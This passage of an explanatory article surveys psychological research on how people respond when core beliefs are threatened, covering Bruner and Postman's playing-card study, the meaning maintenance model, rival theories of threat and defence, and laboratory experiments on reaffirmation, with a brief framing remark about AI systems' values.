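# Meaning maintenance: how people's values respond when their worldview is threatened, and what this suggests about AI systems

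## How people can respond when a core belief is undermined

Meaning maintenance is the effort people make to keep making sense of their experience when something contradicts a belief they rely on. Psychologists have studied it under many names, and *The Meaning Maintenance Model* (Heine, Proulx and Vohs, 2006) combined much of that work into a single theory of how people respond. Someone who stops believing in their religion or their picture of human nature may keep the same values, lose them, or put new energy into something else. A similar question about values now arises for AI systems, which developers train to express values and which can encounter arguments against the beliefs those values seem to rest on.

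### The playing-card experiment

Accounts of the subject often begin with an experiment on playing cards. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 Harvard and Radcliffe students five cards each through a tachistoscope, which displays a picture for a controlled fraction of a second. One to four of each student's five cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on up to a full second. After every exposure the students reported what they had seen, and two correct reports in a row counted as recognition.

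The students recognised normal cards after 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards after 114. At some point, 27 of the 28 students mistook a trick card for an ordinary one. For example, they confidently identified a red six of spades as a six of hearts or a normal six of spades. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students gave compromise answers for the red trick cards, reporting a purple six or a black card in red light.

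Students eventually recognised most of the trick cards, sometimes suddenly and sometimes after a period of sensing that something was wrong without being able to say what. Students who had already seen two or three trick cards needed only about a quarter of the exposure time that others needed for a trick card at the start of the session. Practice on normal cards gave no such benefit, so Bruner and Postman credited the gain mainly to changed expectations, although their design could not fully separate the effects of expectations and practice.

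For a time, some students could neither see the card as normal nor work out what it was. Bruner and Postman called this "disruption". In the most extreme case, the student ended by saying, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!" Disruption occurred in 16 of the 28 students, always with trick cards. Where it occurred, it was brief, making up about 4 per cent of the responses before recognition.

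Later writers made this episode more dramatic than it was. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that the people who failed "often experienced acute personal distress". Bruner and Postman's own report described a mostly perceptual frustration, with some students growing irritated, though Postman told Kuhn that he himself found the cards acutely uncomfortable to look at. Kuhn also reported, correctly, that more than 10 per cent of the trick cards went unrecognised even at the longest exposure. Heine and colleagues misreported this as about 10 per cent of the participants being trapped and distressed.

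The experiment was small, and its participants had nothing at stake. Its main conclusion is also open to doubt. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, a page in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. It quotes their view that the findings do not fit the interpretation that people resist incongruity. The experiment is therefore more useful as an illustration of possible responses than as evidence about how people treat beliefs they live by.

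### Meaning frameworks and threats to them

Knowing what a deck of cards looks like is a small example of a *meaning framework*, a set of expected relations through which a person makes sense of experience. *The Five “A”s of Meaning Maintenance* (Proulx and Inzlicht, 2012) gives two more examples that differ greatly in importance, the expectation that snow will be cold and the expectation that good things will happen to good people. Some frameworks concern what the world contains and how it behaves. Others, including moral beliefs, concern why things happen and what a person ought to do.

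A *meaning violation* is any experience, trivial or grave, that contradicts a framework. A *worldview threat* is an experience or argument that contradicts a belief a person relies on to understand the world or themselves. The contradiction makes it a threat, whether or not the experience is unpleasant. Proulx and Heine (2010) note in *The Frog in Kierkegaard's Beer* that praise can distress people who think poorly of themselves, while bad news that someone fully expected should pose no such threat.

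Proulx and Inzlicht hold that every violation of expectations, from an odd playing card to the death of a child, produces the same kind of bodily unease, which people then try to relieve. Among the critics of this view, Routledge and Vess (2012) replied in *More Than Meets the Eye* that meaning maintenance involves more than violated expectations. Proulx and Inzlicht themselves allow that people can adjust easily to odd playing cards, and that the frameworks people depend on most may be harder to repair. This difference matters because many of the laboratory studies use trivial violations, while most of the cases people care about are grave.

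### Reinterpretation and revision

The two most familiar responses, *revision* and *reinterpretation*, go back to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. Revision, which he called accommodation, means changing the belief to fit the evidence. In one of his tasks, an adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, narrow one, and a young child who judges by height alone thinks there is now more water. The child will keep making this mistake until he learns to take width into account too. Reinterpretation, which Piaget called assimilation, means reading the evidence so that the old belief survives. *Understanding all inconsistency compensation as a palliative response to violated expectations* (Proulx, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones, 2012) uses the example of a white crow. An observer can take it for a dove, which is reinterpretation, or accept that albino crows exist, which is revision.

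Reinterpretation is fast and takes little thought, but Proulx and Heine argue that it is often incomplete and leaves some of the unease behind. Revision resolves the problem more fully but can take a great deal of time and effort. People often cannot attempt it. They may not have consciously noticed the anomaly, they may lack the time or mental capacity to work through it, or the event may be too painful to think about.

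Kuhn found the same pair of responses in the history of science. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both collected the gas now known as oxygen. Priestley thought it was ordinary air with less than the usual phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed burning materials released, and he never accepted that it was a distinct gas. Lavoisier already suspected that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory, and built a new account of combustion around the discovery.

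In a later chapter, *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn argued that scientists hardly ever abandon an established theory because of an anomaly alone. They patch the theory or wait. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth. Nobody took proposals to change the law of gravity very seriously, and in 1750 the mathematician Clairaut showed that the error was in the calculation. Keeping a belief despite contrary evidence can therefore be reasonable.

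Kuhn argued that scientists give up one framework only when they have another to replace it, and that the new one can change what they notice. He wrote in *Revolutions as Changes of World View* that students who had learned that trick cards existed could then identify them at first inspection. This is somewhat stronger than the 1949 figures support, since even students with experience of trick cards needed to see one for about three times as long as a normal card. Kuhn's historical cases also describe professions changing over years or decades, and he said himself that what happens during a crisis is a question for psychologists more than historians.

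### Reaffirmation, disengagement and two further responses

Heine and colleagues added a response that older accounts had left out. They proposed that after a threat, people may commit more strongly to a value or belief unrelated to the threatened one. This response is called *reaffirmation*, or in later papers affirmation or compensatory affirmation. It is based on the hypothesis of *fluid compensation*, which holds that one meaning framework can substitute for another. The substitute doesn't resolve the original problem. For example, someone reminded of death may think better of her own group, but this doesn't change the fact that she will die.

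Proulx and Inzlicht extended the list to five by adding abstraction and assembly. *Abstraction* is finding new patterns in one's surroundings, whether or not they relate to the damaged belief. The patterns may be real ones that a person picks up without trying, or imaginary, as in some conspiracy theories. *Assembly* is building a new framework, such as a better moral theory to replace a cruder one. Proulx and Inzlicht also count creative work as assembly, such as art made after an upheaval, and they describe assembly as the least explored of the five.

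Their list does not include giving up, although they leave open whether other responses exist. *Disengagement* means withdrawing attention, effort or commitment from a threatened belief or value without replacing it. Kuhn supposed that some scientists had left the profession because they could not tolerate a crisis, and that history was unlikely to record their names. People who drift away from a belief are hard to study for much the same reason, since they seldom leave a record of what they now think.

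One person may respond in several of these ways. In experiments that Proulx and colleagues review, students induced to argue for higher tuition fees came to view higher fees more favourably and also affirmed unrelated political beliefs. According to Proulx and Inzlicht, trauma survivors often alternate between reinterpreting the event and revising their assumptions.

### The example of the soul

A woman might value other people because she believes each of them has a soul. If she then reads about patients whose characters changed after brain injuries, the case against souls could start to look strong to her.

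She may reinterpret the evidence, perhaps by deciding that the soul acts through the brain and that brain damage interferes with this. She then keeps both her belief and her reason for valuing people. Or she may conclude that there are no souls, which leaves open how much other people matter. She might then infer that they matter less than she had thought, or decide that what she valued in them was their capacity to love and to suffer, which they clearly still have. Psychologists have no settled name for this last outcome. It can be called *value rescue*, which means continuing to care about something after the belief behind that care has changed, usually by giving a new account of what the valued thing consists in.

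If she responds by reaffirmation, she will commit more strongly to values that have no connection with souls. She might defend her country's traditions more warmly or want longer sentences for thieves. Disengagement would mean that she stops thinking about the subject and lets her charitable work lapse, without forming a new view of whether or why people matter. Abstraction might make her quicker to see patterns in unrelated things, including meaningless coincidences. If she turns to assembly, she will construct a new ethics, perhaps one based on how much people depend on each other. Under it, she might regard others as she did before or quite differently.

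It is easy to run together three questions about her:

- Does she still believe in souls?
- Does she still value other people?
- Does she hold some other value more strongly than before?

A person's beliefs, concern for others and patriotism can change independently. Someone who loses her belief in souls might still care for strangers and become more fiercely patriotic. An experimenter who measured only her patriotism would record reaffirmation and learn nothing about how she treats strangers. If a pollster asked her only about souls, he would record a lost belief and might wrongly assume that she had also stopped caring about others.

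Reinterpretation and value rescue can be hard to tell apart. Suppose she says that "soul" only ever meant a person's capacity to love. If she no longer expects anything to outlast the body, she has given up the belief and saved the value, even though she still uses the word.

Whether a value survives the loss of a belief may also depend on whether the belief produced it. A person who says she values people because they have souls may have cared about them first and learned the doctrine later, as an explanation. Losing the doctrine would then remove a justification but not the source of her concern. If the doctrine produced the concern, its loss should do more damage. Asking for her reasons would not distinguish the two cases, since she would give the same answer in both.

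### The kinds of evidence

Most laboratory experiments on reaffirmation compare people who have been exposed to a threat with people who have not, and measure how strongly each group holds some other value. The *effect size*, d, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so a d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. *Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the most favorable analysis afterwards. *Publication bias* is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, which makes effects look larger than they are. To find out how much of the original pattern holds up, researchers repeat the experiments in replications and pool the results of many experiments in meta-analyses.

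Other research examines whether a value persists after the belief supporting it is undermined. Some experiments directly challenge belief in free will, the soul or God. Outside the laboratory, researchers have followed groups whose prophecies failed, people who left a religion, and people after trauma or bereavement. These people had far more to lose than students looking at painted cards, but they weren't randomly assigned to lose their beliefs, so cause and effect are harder to separate. More recent experiments examine how beliefs and values change in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

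## Theories of why people reaffirm unrelated values

Reaffirmation is harder to explain than reinterpretation or revision, because it does nothing about the threatened belief. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ on what a threat damages and why reaffirming an unrelated value would help.

### The meaning maintenance model

Heine and colleagues argued that psychological needs work like hunger. A hungry person will accept either bread or fish, which suggests that the underlying need is for food in general. In one experiment they reviewed, people criticized for one part of their personality came to rate unrelated parts more highly. In another, people who became aware of an inconsistency in their lives grew more rigid in their opinions on other topics. Heine and colleagues concluded that the needs for self-esteem, certainty and belonging all serve a broader need for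 a coherent picture of the world. They expected people to try to repair a damaged framework first, and to turn to another only if it was beyond repair.

Proulx and Inzlicht later described the model as a sequence of steps. Suppose a man who thinks of himself as honest catches himself lying to a friend. The lie violates his expectation that he will tell the truth. His brain detects the mismatch, which causes unpleasant bodily arousal, and the arousal motivates him to reduce it. He might decide that the lie was a kindness, or accept that he is less honest than he thought. He might instead become more insistent about his politics, which would not resolve whether he is honest.

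Proulx and Inzlicht assign the detection step to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes. It responds when people see the word "red" in green ink and have to name the ink's colour. It also responds when they make mistakes, when they act against their attitudes, and when an outcome is better or worse than they expected. According to the chapter *Neural and motivational mechanics of meaning and threat*, negative or uncertain feedback produces a distinctive electrical signal there. Sleegers and Proulx (2015), in *The comfort of approach*, review a brain-imaging study in which questions about the fear of death produced more activity in the region than questions about dental pain.

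Sleegers and Proulx acknowledge that researchers still dispute what the region does. It may monitor conflicts between possible responses, compare outcomes with expectations, or register an emotional reaction to errors. It becomes active in so many situations that its activity after both a naming error and a thought of death doesn't show that the two affect a person in the same way.

The arousal consists of changes such as narrower blood vessels and sweatier skin. Researchers have recorded it in people who talked with an Asian experimenter who had a southern US accent. They have also recorded raised blood pressure in members of minority groups who believed that discrimination was rampant and then interacted with someone who was not prejudiced. The blood pressure result supports the model because meeting an unprejudiced person is welcome and should be threatening only because it is unexpected.

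People seldom report feeling this arousal. Proulx and Inzlicht wrote that they had never recorded a conscious negative feeling after the violations in their own experiments, so the best evidence that arousal drives the later behaviour is indirect. In a 1974 study by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, students who argued for higher tuition fees did not come to favour them if they had taken a placebo that they were told might make them anxious. Presumably they blamed the pill for their unease, so they did not need to relieve it by changing their views. In later experiments, a similar pill stopped people from putting more faith in God or government after a loss of control, and it removed the effect of a visual anomaly that participants had not consciously noticed. These results suggest that arousal matters, but they do little to favour the meaning maintenance model over the several rival theories that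 also give anxiety a central role.

The last step is relief from the arousal. Proulx and Inzlicht call the behaviour palliative because it can reduce the arousal without solving the problem. They suggest that after a serious violation, reaffirming an unrelated commitment may help only for a while, since the person will run into the same contradiction again, whereas revising the belief prevents this. The model does not predict what happens to a value that depended on the contradicted belief.

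### Rival explanations

The oldest rival is *cognitive dissonance theory*, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. He proposed that people feel discomfort when a belief conflicts with another belief or with something they have done, and that they reduce it by changing one side of the conflict. Proulx and Inzlicht think Festinger came very close to their model. The main difference, in their view, is that he expected the change to concern the same subject as the conflict.

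Claude Steele's *self-affirmation theory* explains why people can respond to a threat by affirming an unrelated value. Steele held that people need to see themselves as good and capable overall. Acting against their principles weakens this view of themselves, and a reminder of anything they value can restore it. In an experiment that Steele published with Thomas Liu in 1983, students who had argued for higher tuition fees did not change their attitude to the fees if they first affirmed unrelated values, because the contradiction no longer reflected so badly on them.

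*Terror management theory*, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon introduced in 1986, centres on death. People know that they will die, and this knowledge could overwhelm them with anxiety. They hold off the anxiety by living up to the standards of a culture that offers either a literal afterlife or a symbolic one, through a nation or a body of work that will outlast them. Experimenters test the theory with *mortality salience*, a reminder of one's own death, usually given through open-ended questions. After a delay, they measure *worldview defence*, which is harsher judgement of people who violate or criticise one's cultural values. The delay matters because the theory distinguishes two kinds of defence. While people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away or resolve to live more healthily. Once the thought has left their conscious attention but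 is still active, they turn to culture and self-esteem.

Aaron Kay and his colleagues proposed *compensatory control theory*, in which people want to believe that events are under control, whether their own or someone else's. When people lose personal control, they put more faith in a God who governs the world or in a government that keeps order. People can therefore replace a lost source of control, but only with another source of control.

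Ian McGregor explains zealous conviction as a response to anxiety about goals. When two goals conflict or something blocks one, a *behavioural inhibition system* in the brain halts what the person is doing, produces anxiety and widens attention. A second system, the *behavioural activation system*, drives eager pursuit of a goal and quiets the first. Ideals can serve as abstract goals when more concrete ones are blocked, and extreme ideals may do so especially well because they leave little room for ambivalence. A zealous conviction therefore relieves *anxious uncertainty* by giving the person something to pursue single-mindedly. McGregor calls this state *reactive approach motivation*. *Motivation for aggressive religious radicalization* (McGregor, Hayes and Prentice, 2015) uses this account to explain why some people join violent religious groups.

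This differs from theories in which a threat depletes a psychological resource and the defence restores it. McGregor and colleagues point out that supporters of such theories could interpret the same burst of hostility as repairing self-esteem, certainty, belonging or control, depending on which theory they favour. They also argue that people usually respond to anxiety constructively, for example by working harder after a failure. Defences that only relieve the anxiety become attractive when a direct solution seems out of reach.

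The *general process model* combines several of these ideas. In *Threat and defense*, Jonas, McGregor, Proulx and colleagues (2014) proposed that every kind of threat confronts people with a discrepancy, which immediately activates brain processes related to anxiety. Early defences arise directly from this anxious, vigilant state and aim at its symptoms. Later defences mute the anxiety by activating approach motivation. These later defences may resolve the discrepancy or only soothe the person, and they may be concrete or abstract, personal or social, depending on the person's character and what the situation makes salient. Like terror management theorists, Jonas and colleagues call the early defences proximal and the later ones distal. But terror management theory separates the two by whether death is in conscious thought, while the general process model separates them by whether the person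 is still anxious or has moved on to approach.

Another synthesis keeps more of the older theories. Hart (2014), in *Toward an Integrative Theory of Psychological Defense*, describes a *security system* with three supports: close relationships, self-esteem and a worldview. Damage to one makes a person insecure, and strengthening another can make up for it. Hart traces the system to early childhood, when a frightened child turns to a parent for comfort. He places all three supports on roughly the same level, rather than treating relationships and self-esteem as merely two more sources of meaning.

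### Where the predictions differ

The table compares what the main theories would predict after four kinds of threat. Some entries are inferences from the proposed mechanisms, because not every theorist discussed every case.

| Theory | Reminder of death | Loss of control | Self-contradiction | Trivial visual anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Change in beliefs that bear on death | Change in beliefs about the event | Change in the attitude or account of the action | Reinterpretation or a corrected belief, and nothing more |
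| Self-affirmation | Affirmation of any valued part of the self | Affirmation of any valued part of the self | A changed attitude, or affirmation of another value | No effect |
| Terror management | Defence of worldview and self-esteem | Defence only if thoughts of death increase | Defence only if thoughts of death increase | No effect |
| Compensatory control | Faith in sources of order, if death seems uncontrollable | Faith in God, government or another source of order | Little effect unless life seems less orderly | No effect |
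| McGregor's account | Strong convictions, if important goals seem blocked | Strong convictions, if important goals seem blocked | Strong convictions, if the person's goals conflict | No effect unless it obstructs a goal |
| Meaning maintenance | Affirmation of any intact framework, with great urgency | Affirmation of any intact framework | A changed attitude, or affirmation of any intact framework | Affirmation of any intact framework, with less urgency |
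| General process model | Anxiety first, then approach | Anxiety first, then approach | Anxiety first, then approach | Anxiety first, then approach, if the anomaly registers as a discrepancy |

Festinger's theory is weakest in explaining self-contradiction. If the discomfort comes from a clash between an attitude and an action, affirming something else should not relieve it. Steele and Liu's result therefore counts against a strict version of the theory. Hart describes a looser version in which defending one's worldview restores a general sense that things fit together. This version could explain the result, but it would be hard to distinguish from the meaning maintenance model.

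Visual anomalies and other trivial violations are the hardest findings for self-affirmation theory to explain. Proulx and Inzlicht describe an experiment in which participants were shown meaningless pairs of words, such as "quickly blueberry", too briefly to notice them. Participants then affirmed their existing beliefs in the same way as people who had thought about death. Hart agrees that such results are difficult to explain as threats to self-esteem or relationships. If the results are reliable, they are also a problem for theories that require a threat to life or to personal control.

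Terror management theory can explain worldview defence even when the threat does not involve death. It holds that self-esteem and cultural beliefs keep thoughts of death out of mind, so damage to either should bring those thoughts back and lead to worldview defence. A humiliating failure that made someone more patriotic would therefore fit the theory. Worldview defence without a rise in thoughts of death would count against it, as would a rise in such thoughts without worldview defence. Immo Fritsche and colleagues reported something close to the second result in 2008. Death-related thoughts increased both in people who thought about an uncontrollable death and in people who thought about choosing how they would die, but only the first group defended their worldview. Hart is cautious about this result because the measure did not show whether unpleasant thoughts in general had increased.

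The same experiment could test compensatory control theory. The theory would lose support if people who had lost control got as much relief from an unrelated value, such as kindness, as from faith in a higher power. McGregor's account would fail if people reacted to threats with strong convictions but showed none of the brain activity or eagerness associated with approach. Hart raises a related difficulty for this account. After reminders of death, people with low self-esteem sometimes protect what they have instead of seeking more, and people high in neuroticism avoid physical sensations, neither of which looks much like approach. According to the general process model, reaffirmation also follows anxiety and reduces it, so evidence against either claim would count against the model.

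One way to test the meaning maintenance model is to compare how strongly people respond to different threats. Heine and colleagues had predicted that people would react more urgently to the thought of their own death than to odd playing cards. Yet Proulx and Inzlicht report that secretly switching one experimenter for another produced reaffirmation of the same kind and degree as a reminder of death, and they treat the similarity as evidence of a shared mechanism. Perhaps a few questions about death in a laboratory are only a mild threat. But if both a larger response to death and an equal one would support the model, the comparison does little to test it.

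### Whether one framework can stand in for any other

The boldest claim of the meaning maintenance model is that when one framework of meaning is threatened, people can reaffirm any other, whatever its content. Proulx and Inzlicht call these frameworks "radically substitutable". Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which different threats led to the same outcome, usually harsher moral judgement or stronger defence of one's culture.

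Routledge and Vess objected to this inference in their commentary on Proulx and Inzlicht. Two threats may lead to the same behaviour through different processes, just as two people may attend the same church for different reasons. The experiments also rely on finding no significant difference between the threats, which is weak evidence that their effects are the same. Routledge and Vess added that death reminders have produced effects that other threats did not. For example, death reminders increased the appeal of fame more than reminders of uncertainty or meaninglessness did.

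They also doubted that death violates expectations. Everyone knows from a fairly early age that they will die, so a reminder of death might better count as confirming an expectation. In their view, death is threatening because people want to live. They cited an experiment by Nathan Heflick and Jamie Goldenberg in which religious, agnostic and atheist participants read an article arguing either for or against life after death. Some then thought about their own death, and all of them evaluated an essay criticising the United States. Thinking about death made participants more defensive of their country, but not if they had read the case for an afterlife. This held even for atheists, whose beliefs the article contradicted. If the defensiveness came only from contradicted beliefs, the article should have made the atheists more defensive.

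In another experiment, Clay Routledge and Jamie Arndt varied the content of the substitute. British participants imagined joining, for the rest of their lives, an organisation that either would or would not continue long after its current members had died. A reminder of death made people more willing to die for England only if they had imagined the organisation that would not last, as terror management theory predicts. If any intact framework would do, that organisation should also have prevented this increase, because it too offered membership of a group.

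Hart argues more broadly that people defend what they want to be true as well as what they expect. If only violated expectations mattered, someone who learned that a tumour was unexpectedly benign should become defensive, while a fan who had predicted his team's heavy defeat should not. Hart concedes that some experiments have found signs of threat after unexpected good news and comfort after expected bad news. But research on close relationships suggests that people's hopes predict their reactions better than their expectations do. People who are insecure in their relationships tend to expect little from others, yet thoughts of separation still make them defensive, and thoughts of loving, responsive people make them less so.

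Proulx and Inzlicht had already partly conceded this. They wrote that content surely affects which framework people affirm when they have a choice, but that experiments usually give them none. A participant who can only set a criminal's punishment cannot show that she would rather have thought about her family or an afterlife. They also replied to the commentaries in *Moderated disanxiousuncertlibrium* (2012), whose title jokingly combines psychologists' many names for the unease. According to Hart, they accept that content can alter the response to a violation but deny that it causes the response. For instance, death might not make a devout person defensive, because it fits her belief in a divine plan. Hart replies that wanting to be loved or to survive can itself cause the defence, whatever the person expects.

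A weaker claim remains, that an unrelated framework can help when nothing more relevant is available, but even this faces contrary evidence. Routledge and Vess describe experiments by Steven Shepherd and colleagues in which people defended only the cultural values that addressed the threat they had just faced. They defended values that offered order after a threat to control, values that offered symbolic immortality after a reminder of death, and their cultural identity after uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that nonsense words can strengthen moral commitments. How much weight each result deserves depends partly on how well it replicates. The existing evidence supports some substitution between frameworks, but it does not establish that any framework can replace any other.

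### Whether the model can be refuted

Proulx and Inzlicht's theory allows five different responses to any threat, so it may seem able to explain whatever people do, whether they change their minds or turn to something unrelated. Proulx and Inzlicht also do not treat the list as complete, so a new kind of response could be added to it.

The idea of a violation is flexible too. Hart points out that because people's beliefs are complex, most experiences will violate some expectations and confirm others. Death confirms the belief that everyone dies, but it can also violate a person's expectation that she will complete her plans. A researcher who looks for a violated expectation only after seeing the response will nearly always find one.

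Proulx and Inzlicht answer that the model is a starting point for finer distinctions. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what determines which of the five responses a person chooses, or which brings the most relief. But they argue that psychologists have been inventing a new theory for each kind of threat, and compare this to having a separate theory of electromagnetism for everything that sparks. In their view, researchers can work out how the threats differ once they recognise what the threats have in common.

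Routledge and Vess thought psychologists could compare the theories of threat without first merging them, just as they had separated dissonance theory from a competing explanation of attitude change. They proposed a test based on the afterlife experiment. After a reminder of death, information that contradicts people's beliefs should sometimes comfort them if it offers hope of survival. As Routledge and Vess understood the meaning maintenance model, such information should not comfort people whose expectations had just been violated.

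The list of five responses is a classification, so evidence could show that it is unhelpful but could hardly show that it is false. The proposed chain of causes is easier to test. If violations led to reaffirmation without any measurable arousal, or if reaffirmation did not reduce the arousal, the model would be wrong about why people reaffirm. Because people often do not feel the arousal, tests must rely on bodily measures or on methods like the placebo pill. Routledge and Vess cite an unfavourable study in which some of the bodily effects associated with violated expectations did not account for worldview defence after reminders of death.

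The model would be even easier to disprove if it predicted which response people will choose. Tullett, Teper and Inzlicht (2011) suggest in *Confronting Threats to Meaning* that the choice between direct and indirect defence depends on whether a person thinks of the threat concretely or abstractly, an idea Hart considers promising. Experimenters could vary how people think about the same threat and specify the expected response in advance. Heine and McGregor suggest, in different forms, that people turn to unrelated commitments when direct repair looks impossible. Experimenters could test this in a similar way, and it would count against the suggestion if people reaffirmed unrelated values just as readily when an easy repair was available.

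The rival theories are not much easier to refute. Hart knew of only one study, with 26 participants, that had found statistical evidence that death reminders make people defensive by bringing thoughts of death to mind. His own theory can also fit many different results, because he holds that a threat to relationships, self-esteem or meaning will weaken the other two. An experimenter who tried to threaten only one would therefore threaten all three, and would find it very hard to show which had caused the response. Hart also allows that different threats may make people defensive through different processes.

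## Laboratory experiments on reaffirmation after a threat

In most experiments on reaffirmation, participants make a judgement on an unrelated subject within a few minutes of the threat.

### The switched experimenter

In *The Case of the Transmogrifying Experimenter*, Proulx and Heine (2008) looked for a threat and a value that had nothing in common. Their first experiment, Study 1a, had 81 participants, all Canadian-born psychology students. The control group answered questions about entertainment. A second group answered the same questions, but partway through, the experimenter opened a filing cabinet to fetch the next form and stepped back. An identically dressed woman took her place, shut the cabinet and carried on. A third group answered two questions about their own death.

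Everyone then filled in a mood questionnaire and read an invented arrest report about a prostitute. Participants imagined being the judge and set her bond, the money she would have to put up to leave jail before trial, at any amount up to $999. Terror management researchers had used this *bond measure* since 1989, reasoning that prostitution is illegal and offends common views about relationships, so people who set a higher bond are affirming a value they already hold.

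The control group set an average bond of about $333, compared with $473 among people who had met the switched experimenter and $528 among those who had thought about death. The two threatened groups combined set higher bonds than the control group (d = 0.70), but this figure does not measure the effect of the switch alone. The bonds of the two threatened groups did not differ reliably, and Proulx and Heine took this as support for their view that people respond to both threats in the same way. But with about 27 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

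In Study 1b, Proulx and Heine tested whether the switch had brought death to mind, as a terror management theorist might argue. The study used 46 students, male experimenters and no death questions. Before setting the bond, participants completed word fragments, such as "coff" followed by two blanks, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". People who had met the switched experimenter produced no more death-related words than the control group (1.04 on average, against 1.19), but they still set a higher bond ($466, against $248). Proulx and Heine acknowledged that a more sensitive test might have detected thoughts of death.

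Only five people in the switch groups of these two experiments noticed that the experimenter had changed, and Proulx and Heine left them out of the analysis. Most of the others were astonished when they learned of the switch. Proulx and Heine concluded that these people had registered it unconsciously, but the only evidence that it affected them is the higher bond, and that difference could be a fluke.

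### Absurd stories and paintings

Proulx, Heine and Vohs (2010), in *When Is the Unfamiliar the Uncanny?*, used threats that people might find in a library or gallery. In their first experiment, 52 students read either Aesop's parable of the tortoise and the hare or Franz Kafka's *An Imperial Message*, in which an emperor's best messenger struggles through endless obstacles and never gets out of the palace. After a short filler task, the students rated how important their birth country, nationality and first language were to their identity. On a scale from 3 to 27, Kafka's readers averaged 21.0 and Aesop's 18.2, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation.

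This outcome involves no punishment, which is an advantage over the bond measure. But the parables differed in more than absurdity. Students were likely to know Aesop's story already, and Kafka's suggests that effort is futile, which could threaten a belief in fairness. Proulx and colleagues acknowledged both problems and designed their next experiment to avoid them.

In that experiment, 90 students read a comic piece and then set the prostitute's bond. Two of the three groups read the same Monty Python parody of the Biggles books, adventure stories about a British airman. In the parody, the airmen take drugs, and the story breaks off after a sexual assault in mid-air. One group knew it was a parody, while the other expected a classic adventure story for boys. The third group read an ordinary joke with a punch line. The students who expected an adventure story set an average bond of $475,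 compared with $346 for those who knew about the parody and $351 for those who read the joke. The effect size (d) for the misled group against the other two was 0.54.

Because both Biggles groups read the same words, the experiment is good evidence that expectations mattered, but weaker evidence that violating an expectation was enough by itself. Sexual violence is more offensive in a book that claims to be for children, and offended readers might punish a prostitute for reasons closely related to what offended them. Among the misled students, those who found the story funnier tended to set lower bonds (a correlation of −0.34). Proulx and colleagues suggested that these students had made sense of the story as a joke, but people who laugh at a story are also less likely to be offended by it.

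The last experiment measured the wish for order. Some of the 124 students studied René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man*, in which an apple hides a man's face. Others studied a landscape by John Constable or an abstract painting by Willem de Kooning, or wrote about entertainment or their own death. They then rated their agreement with 12 statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". Out of a possible 108 points, the Magritte group averaged 69.9 and the death group 66.0, while the other groups averaged between 53 and 57. The effect size (d) for the two threat groups compared with the rest was 0.95. Proulx and colleagues had predicted that the de Kooning would have no effect, because people don't expect an abstract painting to show familiar things in their usual places. The experiment used only one painting of each kind, so it could not show that absurd art in general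 has this effect. It also measured the wish for certainty rather than how strongly students held a particular value.

### Nonsense words and hidden patterns

Other experiments tested abstraction, the search for new patterns after a threat. In 2009 Proulx and Heine gave students an absurd story by Kafka and then asked them to copy out strings of letters such as XXRVTM. The students did not know that rules governed the order of the letters. They then picked out new strings that seemed to follow the same pattern. Students who had read the story picked more strings than a control group did, and their choices were more accurate. Other people recalled times when they had behaved inconsistently and then argued that they had no single, unified self, and they showed similar gains. In UC Santa Barbara's *Reading Kafka Improves Learning, Suggests UCSB Psychology Study*, Proulx explained that the brain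 responds to something senseless by looking for structure elsewhere.

Randles, Proulx and Heine (2011), in *Turn-frogs and careful-sweaters*, made the threat much smaller. Participants sorted words on a screen as pleasant or unpleasant. In the 42 milliseconds between each word and the pattern that covered it, a pair of other words could appear. One group was shown sensible pairs, such as "turn-left" and "bull-frog". The other was shown the same words recombined into nonsense, such as "turn-frog" and "bull-left". Just over half of the participants in the first experiment could tell that two words had appeared, but nobody could name any of them.

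Randles and colleagues analysed results from 133 people and found that those who received nonsense pairs were then more accurate at the letter-string task. About 74 per cent of the strings they picked were correct, against 68 per cent for the others (d = 0.38), but unlike Kafka's readers, they did not pick more strings. The opposite happened in a later experiment in *Is Dissonance Reduction a Special Case of Fluid Compensation?* (Randles, Inzlicht and colleagues, 2015), where students who had argued against their own views picked more strings but were no more accurate. Either change can count as abstraction under the meaning maintenance model, which makes its prediction easier to confirm. The model does not explain why a threat sometimes makes people look harder for patterns and at other times only makes them better at finding them.

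In their second experiment, Randles and colleagues recruited 97 people, with an average age of 30, beside a beach in Vancouver. Some received nonsense word pairs, some received sensible pairs, and for others the word "death" appeared in the gap. The participants then set the prostitute's bond. They set it higher after nonsense pairs (d = 1.05) and after the word "death" (d = 0.61) than after sensible pairs.

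A full standard deviation would be a surprisingly large effect for words that people could not report having seen. But the groups had only about 32 people each, and the bonds were so unevenly distributed that the researchers had to transform them before the main analysis. A check that repeatedly resampled the data supported the result, but according to a footnote, a test with fewer assumptions about the distribution gave an inconsistent pattern. So even if the effect is real, the experiment is weak evidence of how strongly trivial violations affect people.

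### Whether arousal drives the response

Proulx and Heine used Zanna and Cooper's placebo method to test whether arousal drove the response even though participants did not report it. The method relies on *misattribution of arousal*, or crediting a bodily state to the wrong cause. If arousal drives the response, people who can blame it on a pill or a drink should respond less. Otherwise, their beliefs about the pill should make no difference.

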